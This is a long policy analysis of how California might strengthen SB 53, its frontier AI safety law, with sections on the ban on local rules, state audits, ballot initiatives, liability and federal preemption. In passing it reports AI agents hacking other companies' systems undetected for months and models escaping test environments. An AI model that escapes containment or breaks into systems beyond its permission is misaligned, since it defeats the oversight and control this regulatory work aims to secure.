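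State legislators could use the city bans as a model, including San Francisco's definition, which was limited to private data. But the state law went further, so they did not just copy that definition. They also had another reason to act, because the US Department of Justice had sued RealPage, the leading supplier of the software, in August 2024, and California's attorney general had joined the case. The state law came about a year after the first local ban, too soon for much evidence about rents to have accumulated. San Francisco's ban may have hastened the state law, but its effect is hard to separate from the lawsuit's.

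#### Soda taxes

Berkeley voters approved a tax on sugary drinks in 2014, and Albany, Oakland and San Francisco followed. By 2017 soft drink companies had spent more than $40 million fighting local taxes in California, according to Santa Cruz Local. In 2018 they backed a statewide ballot measure that would have required two-thirds of voters to approve any local tax increase, including taxes for libraries and public safety. Legislators gave in and barred new local taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031, and the measure's backers dropped it.

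One supporter of the deal that banned local soda taxes in California called it a "temporary pause" that would let the state work on a statewide approach to diabetes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018). No statewide tax followed. KFF Health News' *Another Soda Tax Bill Dies. Another Win for Big Soda* reports that a bill for one died the next year, as did bills to put health warnings on sugary drinks and to remove the drinks from checkout aisles. A later bill to restore cities' power to tax soda stalled without a hearing.

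State soda taxes had also failed before 2018, so the bar does not fully explain why none has passed since. It did stop at least one city for several years. Santa Cruz was preparing a tax in 2018 and dropped it. The four older taxes continued to produce evidence and revenue. Berkeley's voters doubled theirs in November 2026 (Dembosky, *Residents of Berkeley, California, vote to double their soda tax*, 2026), with 76.3% in favor in an early count (Berkeley vs. Big Soda, *Berkeley Voters Approve Measure AA, Expanding Nation's First Sugary Drink Tax*, 2026). Legislators can study the taxes' effects, but businesses have no reason to demand a state tax when the number of local taxes cannot grow.

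Soda companies also had different goals from grocers. Grocers could adapt to one bag rule more easily than to many, but soda companies were better off with no tax than with a uniform one. They had enough money to make legislators an offer that was hard to refuse when only four cities had acted, well before local taxes could spread enough to make a state tax seem preferable.

### Would city rules on frontier AI have the same effect?

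Much of the argument about conflicting AI rules, including Anthropic's warning about a "patchwork", is about states versus Congress. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, notes that SB 53 limits local governments, but overstates the bar as covering any local law on frontier developers. The arguments below apply evidence from other subjects to cities and AI.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the grocery business. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53's rules for large developers cover about five to eight companies. They do not have shops in 120 cities, so they would be unlikely to face 120 ordinances and ask the state to replace them. Soda is a better guide than bags on this point, because a small group of rich companies can organise quickly to stop local rules, as the soda companies did.

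However, the developers' locations favour local rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. San Francisco's bag ordinance covered only the city's shops, but an audit ordinance there would apply to two of the leading developers. Rules in these three Bay Area cities could cover most American frontier developers. If the rules differed, those companies might soon ask the state for one standard. They might also move some of their work, and a city that feared losing jobs and tax revenue might keep its rule mild.

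A city could learn less from an AI ordinance than from a plastic bag ban or a soda tax, whose effects it can measure by counting bags on a beach or tracking soda sales. If San Francisco required audits for five years and no catastrophe occurred, that would be little evidence that the audits worked, because catastrophes are rare anyway. The city could still learn how long an audit takes, what it costs, and whether outside auditors find weaknesses that a developer's own tests missed. Those answers would be useful to legislators if they reconsidered the audit requirement they removed from SB 53.

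City governments would struggle to judge a report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise, and cities would have to compete with developers to hire them. Local agencies already have trouble with easier work, such as checking vendors' answers on the GovAI Coalition's forms. A city could leave the technical judgment to independent auditors, but it would still need someone who could tell whether an auditor was competent.

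Harms that cross city limits are a good reason to prefer state, national or international rules, but they also make a pressure valve effect less likely. Diners in a city with smoke-free restaurants have clean air whatever the rest of the state does, so they may lose interest in a state law. Auditing local developers would not protect San Francisco residents from a model trained in Texas, so people worried about catastrophe would have reason to keep lobbying. Shipan and Volden suggested, but did not test, that a snowball effect is more likely when cities have only partial power over a problem.

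Suppose San Francisco required an audit before release and Mountain View required its own tests. A company with offices in both cities might have to satisfy both before releasing one product. The duplication could take safety researchers away from more useful work. Defenders of local rules can answer that this kind of inconvenience led grocers to support a state law. But companies could instead ask the state to abolish the local rules, and legislators barred local rules in SB 53 before any such conflict arose.

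California also acted on frontier AI without a local example to copy, when Wiener proposed SB 1047 and then SB 53. Other states may be a more important influence. Shipan and Volden found that, for a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with an antismoking law raised the odds of adopting one in a given year by 59%. This result was more consistent than the effect of local laws. Section 5(f) does not affect what California can learn from New York or Illinois.

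The bar on local rules therefore probably does less to hold back future state law than a bar on bag ordinances would have done in 2005. The most valuable thing it prevents is a trial of compulsory audits in San Francisco, which could have given legislators evidence and developers a reason to negotiate. Such a trial was possible but unlikely, because the city would have needed expertise, money for lawyers and a council willing to confront large local employers.

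### Pressure from a rule that courts may strike down

A city can still pass an ordinance that it expects a company to challenge, and the financial privacy laws show that a local rule can have some influence before the state cancels it. Santa Cruz's council, for example, put a soda tax on the ballot in 2024 even though state law forbade one, and 52% of voters approved it after opponents had spent $2.8 million. The American Beverage Association sued. On 29 June 2026, Judge Stephen Acquisto ruled that the city's right to levy the tax as a charter city prevailed over the state's bar.

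Several other cities were watching the Santa Cruz case to see whether they could propose their own taxes on sugary drinks, according to *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes* (2026), a statement by ChangeLab Solutions, which supports such taxes. The ruling may be overturned on appeal, and Santa Cruz cannot spend the tax revenue until the dispute ends.

San Francisco would find an AI audit requirement harder to defend as a municipal affair than a local tax. If the city lost early in court, developers would have no ordinance to worry about and legislators would have little reason to respond. In 2003 the banks faced both local ordinances and a measure that was ready for the state ballot. A city whose AI ordinance would not survive in court would probably need a similar threat to get the state to act.

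## Other ways to stronger rules at state level

Section 5(f) binds only local bodies. The Legislature, state agencies, California's voters and the courts are as free to act as they were before, and the clause doesn't affect other states. But few of these bodies can make a frontier developer hire an outside auditor, and in December 2026 the Legislature was the closest to requiring it.

### What the Legislature can change

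The Legislature can amend SB 53 the same way it passed the bill, with a majority in each house and the governor's signature. It could restore the audits or raise the penalties. It could also delete section 5(f), or keep it but exempt stricter local rules, which would make SB 53 a minimum standard.

If legislators deleted the clause, a developer could still argue that SB 53 occupies the field by implication. San Francisco would have a good answer, because legislators who remove an express bar presumably want to allow local rules again. It would be safer for the city to pass its ordinance after the repeal, since a court might not revive one that section 5(f) had already voided.

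A bill can be weakened or blocked at several points. The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the audits from SB 53 in 2025 without a full Assembly vote on them. The governor can veto a bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

### The verification laws of 2026

In 2026 the Legislature set up a system for outside checks on AI through SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety. Developers' participation is voluntary, according to a California Senate press release from McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency will set the requirements for these organizations.

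An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have had the agency establish a California AI Standards and Safety Commission (Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026)). The Senate Appropriations Committee passed that version 5–2 on 22 January, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later (FastDemocracy's *SB 813*). The title of the final act, which Newsom approved on 9 September, does not mention the commission (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

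Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. The 2025 version set minimum standards for audits under state statutes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). SB 53 does not require an audit, so such standards would affect frontier developers' safety audits only if legislators added an audit requirement.

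The two laws make a compulsory audit more practical because they will give the state a way to identify competent auditors. They are weaker evidence that one would pass, since SB 53 also lost votes in the Senate once it imposed safety duties on developers.

### Newsom's proposals for compulsory audits

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom asked for advice on much stronger ones. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on the feasibility of at least four changes to state law:

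- large frontier developers would have to let verification organizations work inside their laboratories and conduct periodic audits
- an independent organization would verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- frontier models would need a "kill switch", which a verification organization would keep testing
- developers would have to report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model

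Newsom could not impose these duties himself. The order instructs state agencies, and only a statute can change what private companies must do under SB 53.

The agency published its 85-page report on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations go beyond Newsom's four questions, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and the reactions in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

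| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Developers describe how they use assessors | Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Dangerous models | No state power to shut them down | Verified shutdown plans, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown |
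| AI that designs its own successor without human input | No limit | A state power to cap its development and use |
| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Heavy spending on AI research would also qualify |

A company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a dangerous model before it earns enough revenue to count as a large developer.

The proposed change to incident reports would close another gap. SB 53 does not treat a model's escape from a test environment as a reportable loss of control if nobody is injured, even if the model breaks into another company's computers. The developer has to report such an escape only if it fits another of the act's categories. According to the governor's office, dozens of recent escapes prompted the recommendations.

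Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Auditors who depend on a developer for future work have a reason to be lenient, so this choice could determine whether the audits find much. The scope is also unclear. Newsom's office describes minimum standards for "all AI companies", which could include thousands of small firms, while his September order asked mainly about frontier developers.

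The governor's collection of reactions to the plan contains only praise, some of it from people with a stake in the outcome. Andrew Freedman, who welcomed the emphasis on verification organizations, has a social media account that uses the name of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, also supported the plan. The collection therefore helps little in predicting how hard AI companies will fight the plan.

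The published summaries of the report do not propose repealing section 5(f). Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 53, which he signed in 2025, does not let California's cities treat the state's framework as a floor.

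### The new governor and the calendar

Any new statute will probably depend on Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November 2026 governor's race and takes office in January. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

Becerra was much more definite after the election, promising to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety", he said. He did not list a cap on AI that designs its successors. That proposal may be the hardest to pass because it would limit how companies do research.

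Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had written bills based on the report. He did not name them, but *With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) identified two senators with relevant proposals. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney wants state safety standards and compulsory evaluations. Lawmakers had also questioned AI executives at a committee hearing in October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

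Newsom would prefer a special session, which a governor can call on a particular subject. He was waiting for legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). The new Legislature takes office on 7 December, and Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to make the decision. Newsom also planned an executive order for the following week to let agencies start preparing for laws the Legislature had not yet passed.

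Newsom said bills from a special session could take effect immediately. Under the California Constitution, immediate effect requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house. A special-session bill that passes by a simple majority takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Most bills from a regular session take effect the following January.

The state would also need auditors. Newsom's September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first tasks under the auditor law. If legislators required audits from the spring of 2027, developers might have no approved organization to hire. A law passed in the 2027 regular session could start the audits in January 2028, still two years earlier than under the version of SB 53 that legislators weakened in 2025.

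California will probably strengthen SB 53 in some way by the end of 2027. Wider incident reporting looks likely, because it costs little and the recent escapes show why the state needs it. Compulsory outside verification seems somewhat more likely than not. Two governors of the same party support it and the state is already preparing to approve verifiers, but the industry persuaded legislators to narrow SB 53 in 2025 and can lobby the same committees again.

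### What state agencies can do now

State agencies can write rules only where a statute gives them the power, and SB 53 gives them very little. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that name a federal law or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting incidents. According to the text in AGORA, the federal standard must be equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses this option violates SB 53 if it fails to follow the federal standard.

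The office cannot use this power to tighten the rules for everyone, because each developer decides whether to switch. Switching could even leave the state with less information, since the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California.

The Department of Technology can only advise on the act's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model whether the act will apply, and whether outsiders could check this. It must also follow a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. If the department agrees with the November report that revenue is a poor test of a large developer, legislators will have a second official recommendation to act on.

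State agencies can also supply evidence for stronger rules. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the developers. The Attorney General must publish a similar summary of whistleblower reports. If a summary included several serious incidents, it could help an audit bill more than a city's trial of audits would.

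#### Powers under other statutes

The California Privacy Protection Agency comes closest to having its own audit power. It enforces the state's consumer privacy law, and since January 2026 its regulations have required many businesses to assess privacy risks and arrange cybersecurity audits. The largest businesses must complete their first audits by April 2028.

These rules apply to AI companies that handle enough Californians' personal information, and a security audit might reveal weaknesses that would also let a thief copy a model's weights. But the agency's authority comes from privacy law, so it could not require a test of whether a model helps people make a virus. A company may also use an internal auditor who is sufficiently independent.

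The state can also set conditions as a buyer, many of which a governor can impose without a new statute. In March 2026 Newsom ordered changes to state AI contracts (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). According to his September order, the changes aim to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Becerra could add a requirement for an outside safety audit of any frontier model that state departments use. Developers would find this condition harder to refuse than one set by San José, because the state buys far more.

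In a crisis, the governor could go further under California's Emergency Services Act, which allows him to proclaim a state of emergency when conditions create extreme danger to people or property, and then issue orders with the force of law. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use the state's "existing authorities", without naming any. The emergency powers might support an order to disconnect a model that was attacking hospitals. They would be a poor basis for yearly audits, because the governor must end the emergency once conditions allow, and a court would want to see a present danger rather than a general concern about AI.

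### The statewide initiative

Californians can pass a state law through an initiative. Supporters must collect valid signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 546,651 signatures for the 2026 ballot. If a majority of voters approve the measure, it becomes law without approval from the Legislature or the governor.

A statewide initiative could require audits, create an AI safety agency or repeal section 5(f). Section 5(f) could not block the initiative, because it would be state law. The initiative would have to keep to one subject. It would also have to define the companies by general criteria, because the state constitution does not allow an initiative to impose a duty on a named private corporation.

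#### How campaigners won the privacy law

An initiative can lead to a change in the law before anyone votes on it. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign to put a consumer privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. The campaign submitted about 629,000 signatures, well more than it needed.

A 2014 law allowed sponsors to withdraw an initiative before it formally qualified for the ballot. Mactaggart offered to do so if the Legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June 2018. Legislators wrote one in about a week and passed it with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on the deadline. Mactaggart then withdrew his measure.

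Technology companies had good reason to accept the bill because they could hope to weaken the new act later, as they tried to do in 2019. The Legislature can amend its own statutes by majority vote, but it can change a voter-approved law only with the voters' consent, unless the measure allows amendments.

Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, which about 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It strengthened the privacy act, created the California Privacy Protection Agency, and let legislators amend the law by majority vote only if the changes are consistent with its purpose. If an AI safety initiative contained a similar clause, an appropriations committee could not remove the audits a few years later.

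The 2018 act voided local rules, as did the 2003 bank privacy law, which also followed a ballot threat. Campaigners who want cities to keep their powers would have to negotiate for that as part of the deal.

#### AI measures and the 2028 ballot

AI companies have already used the initiative process. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, filed a measure on AI and children for the 2026 ballot. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations agreed to support a combined version, which dealt with how chatbots treat minors, not with catastrophic risk. Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology in September 2026, although children's safety was popular in the Legislature regardless of the ballot measure.

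Frontier safety would be harder to campaign on than privacy. A privacy measure offered every voter new rights over their own data, whereas an audit of tests for biological weapons is technical and its benefits are hard to see. The recent escapes may have made the danger easier to explain.

Opponents' spending would be a bigger obstacle. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on the successful campaign for Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from a state employment law. The largest AI developers could afford to spend as much against an audit measure. They could also put a milder measure on the same ballot to confuse voters or win over moderate ones.

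Statewide initiatives normally appear only on November ballots in even-numbered years, so the next chance is November 2028. An initiative is slower than a bill in 2027, and most useful as a threat if that bill fails.

### Liability in the courts

Courts can make a developer pay for harm that an audit would have prevented, though they cannot write an audit rule for the whole industry. Under California's general negligence law, a person who fails to take reasonable care must compensate those hurt as a result. Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves duties under other law, so a developer that complies with the act can still be negligent.

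Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its model for biological weapons risks but skips the test, and an attacker uses the model to make a toxin that kills 60 people. The Attorney General could seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, while the victims' families could sue for all their losses.

The families could use SB 53 in several ways:

- They could argue that the company did not meet the standard it had set for itself.
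- They could compare its conduct with other developers' published frameworks, which show what careful companies do.
- They could ask the court to presume negligence, because California law allows that when someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent.
- They could quote the act's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

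AB 316, a 2025 law, also prevents a company that developed or modified an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This would matter most if an AI agent caused the harm without instructions from an attacker.

The families' main difficulty would be proving causation. The company would argue that the attacker was responsible, that he could have found the same information elsewhere, or that the missing test would not have detected the danger. A court might accept that the crime was foreseeable, since developers test for this kind of misuse, but the families would still have to show that the model made a real difference.

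Liability has two other weaknesses as a substitute for regulation. It usually applies after people have been hurt, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company can pay for. A developer that would go bankrupt after $50 billion in claims has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion loss than a $50 billion one. But if insurers began to demand independent audits before covering developers, liability could produce some of the precautions that the Legislature dropped.

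Families have so far used ordinary liability law mainly to sue over harm to individuals. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In cases like theirs, courts may decide whether a chatbot counts as a product and how far a developer must anticipate misuse. Those rulings would also affect a later case about a catastrophe.

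#### The Attorney General as a negotiator

The Attorney General can also obtain commitments that go beyond SB 53. OpenAI began as a charity, and the Attorney General supervises charitable assets in California. When the company restructured in October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments that included prioritizing safety.

This gave the state influence over a leading frontier developer without a new statute. But it depended on OpenAI's unusual history, and Bonta would have had no similar influence over Google or Meta. With most developers, the Attorney General must, like local prosecutors, wait for a violation and then seek stricter terms in a settlement.

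### New York, Illinois and other states

A developer that wants customers nationwide must also follow other states' laws. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition, and the law now mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

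The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also planned an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, while California divides the work between agencies with narrow roles.

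New York's deadline could improve practice in California, because a company that has to investigate an incident within three days for New York will have most of the facts ready for California. The benefit is limited, since the company doesn't have to report to California any sooner. A compulsory audit in New York would have a larger effect, because developers generally sell the same model in both states, so the audit would also protect Californians.

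Under SB 53's approach, as Ziosi describes it, companies design their own safety practices and governments verify their claims. Other states that copy this approach will spread California's standards more than raise them. An Illinois or New York law that barred local rules would restrict Chicago or New York City but would not change San Francisco's position.

The US Constitution leaves states some room to set stronger rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. New York could rely on that decision to defend a law requiring audits of models sold there. It would have a weaker case for controlling what a California company does with a model it never sells in New York.

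### The routes in order of promise

The estimates below give the chance of a new, binding safety duty on frontier developers by the end of 2028. The options are ordered by both that chance and the likely strength of the rule, assuming Congress does not intervene.

| Route | Strongest realistic result | Who or what could block it | Result by December 2026 | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
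| Legislature | State standards with compulsory outside audits | Committees, industry lobbying, a veto | Voluntary verification and an auditor registry | Likely |
| Other states | An audit that covers models sold nationwide | Their own legislatures and governors | Laws similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports in New York | About even |
| Statewide initiative | The same as the Legislature, with protection from later amendment | Cost, opposing campaigns, voters | No rule on catastrophic risk | Unlikely, but useful as a threat |
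| State purchasing | An audit of models the state uses | The governor, or vendors that refuse the terms | Contract reforms on civil rights and privacy | Possible, for vendors only |
| Courts and the Attorney General | Damages, or safety commitments in a settlement | Problems of proof, or a lack of suitable cases | OpenAI's commitments of 2025 | Possible, for individual companies |
| Existing agency powers | Security audits under privacy law | The limits of each agency's statute | Privacy and cybersecurity rules | Unlikely for catastrophic risk |

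A ballot initiative could produce a stronger law than the Legislature would, but it ranks below seeking rules in other states because it needs a wealthy sponsor and cannot reach the ballot before 2028. Court cases could become much more important after a serious accident, when plaintiffs would have losses to claim and juries would have less sympathy for developers.

The Legislature's lead over a ballot initiative depends on what it does in 2027. If an audit bill fails that year, campaigners will have until late June 2028 to qualify an initiative for the November ballot, and legislators will have until then to offer them a deal.

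## What federal preemption would leave

If Congress barred states from exceeding a federal standard, California's Legislature could lose the power to require outside audits, which it has already taken from the state's cities. Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The section changes little, because federal law would prevail anyway, but it suggests that the rest of the act stays in force if federal law displaces one part.

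Congress had not passed a preemption law by the end of November 2026. Over the previous 18 months, its proposals had changed from a ten-year halt on state AI regulation to federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

### Why an executive order cannot cancel SB 53

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution ranks the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can override a state statute only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling.

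Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. No federal statute gives an agency general power over catastrophic risk from frontier models. The privacy group EPIC therefore argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

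### The moratorium and the executive order

The House of Representatives passed the broadest preemption proposal in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, with some exceptions. SB 53 would have been unenforceable until 2035. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

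In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language for another attempt at preemption. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out.

President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its two main tools were a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a ban on giving part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

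Neither tool repeals a state law. A state can keep its law and forgo the broadband money, and the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law makes that argument difficult.

A free speech argument would be more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content. A developer could likewise object to being required to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that courts allow governments to require factual statements about a product, and that the First Amendment restricts mandatory safety tests less than mandatory publication.

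The task force is not known to have sued over SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the preemption fight mentions the order but no such suit.

The White House also asked Congress to act, because the order could not preempt state laws on its own. In its framework of 20 March 2026, it sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released her own draft for a single federal rulebook. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented it as a solution to "the patchwork of state laws". In 2025 Blackburn had led the effort to strip the moratorium from the budget bill, evidently because it would have blocked state laws without putting federal ones in their place.

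### The House draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. The draft combines federal duties with a three-year bar on state laws. Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had already faced significant opposition over the bar.

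Section 121 would preempt "any state or local law or regulation specifically targeting the development of AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It would leave in place general laws, common law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The preemption would expire three years after enactment.

In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed independent verification organization to check whether they followed their own frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. SB 53 does not require either check.

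The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it would spare them. DLA Piper's reading fits the summary better, because SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models and the frameworks it requires cover decisions made during development. But California could have defended the transparency report requirement as a rule about deployment, since developers publish the report when they release a model.

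Some safety advocates thought the draft offered too little in exchange for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one group's complaint that the draft did not do enough about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier safety provisions, and Obernolte introduced the result as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The bill's bar on state rules has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects, and the federal duties are stricter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases.

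The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months:

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework |
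| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

The verifier would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine models the company uses only in-house. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

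Section 9 is the price of these duties. It forbids any "State or political subdivision" to adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects:

- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risk
- audits and other outside assessment of that work
- reports of safety incidents to government

San Francisco's audit ordinance falls squarely within the second subject, and so would the compulsory audits that Newsom's advisers recommended.

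#### What "new" means

The word "new" makes it less certain whether SB 53 itself would be preempted. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, either because they took effect before the federal bill or because a federal law with similar duties makes them familiar. If either argument succeeded, the state could keep enforcing them.

Developers would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties. They could cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at which the clause "is aimed". A sponsor's summary is not law, but it is good evidence of the drafters' intent, and a court would probably side with the developers.

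On that reading, California might be unable to enforce its framework requirements for many months before the federal ones began. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire their first auditor. Licensed verifiers would come later still, up to a year after the Commerce Department approved one with room for a client. Congress could close this gap by delaying section 9 until the federal duties applied.

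#### What California could still do

Because section 9 lists subjects instead of covering AI development as a whole, it would leave some state powers in place. These are the likely results for California if the July text became law:

| State or local measure | Likely effect of section 9 |
|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Barred, unless "new" saves them |
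| Compulsory outside audits | Barred |
| SB 53's protection of whistleblowers | Survives, because it is not one of the three subjects |
| Minimum safeguards set by the state | Uncertain |
| A state power to shut down a dangerous model | Uncertain |
| Safety terms in state government purchasing | Expressly preserved |
| Safety terms in a city's purchasing | Not expressly preserved, but probably valid |
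| Negligence suits and other general laws | Preserved |

Section 9 does not expressly preempt a state rule ordering developers to, say, keep model weights on isolated computers, but it would make such a rule hard to enforce. California could not send an auditor to check a company's compliance or require the company to disclose it, because Section 9 expressly preempts both. The state might learn of a violation only from an employee or after an accident. A developer would also argue that state safeguards are impliedly preempted because they conflict with the federal scheme. It would make the same argument if California shut down a model that the Secretary of Commerce had decided to leave running.

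In exchange, the state's Attorney General could opt in to the federal scheme, which would let him receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. City attorneys could not opt in. San Francisco's city attorney could try to enforce the federal duties through California's Unfair Competition Law, but a developer would object that Congress had chosen other enforcers.

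In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the act's preemption clause and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. SB 53's whistleblower chapter would fill only part of that gap, because its protections are limited to employees in California.

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after 23 July, when it was introduced and referred to two House committees.

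### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report of 11 September that relied on accounts from aides and others close to the talks. The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

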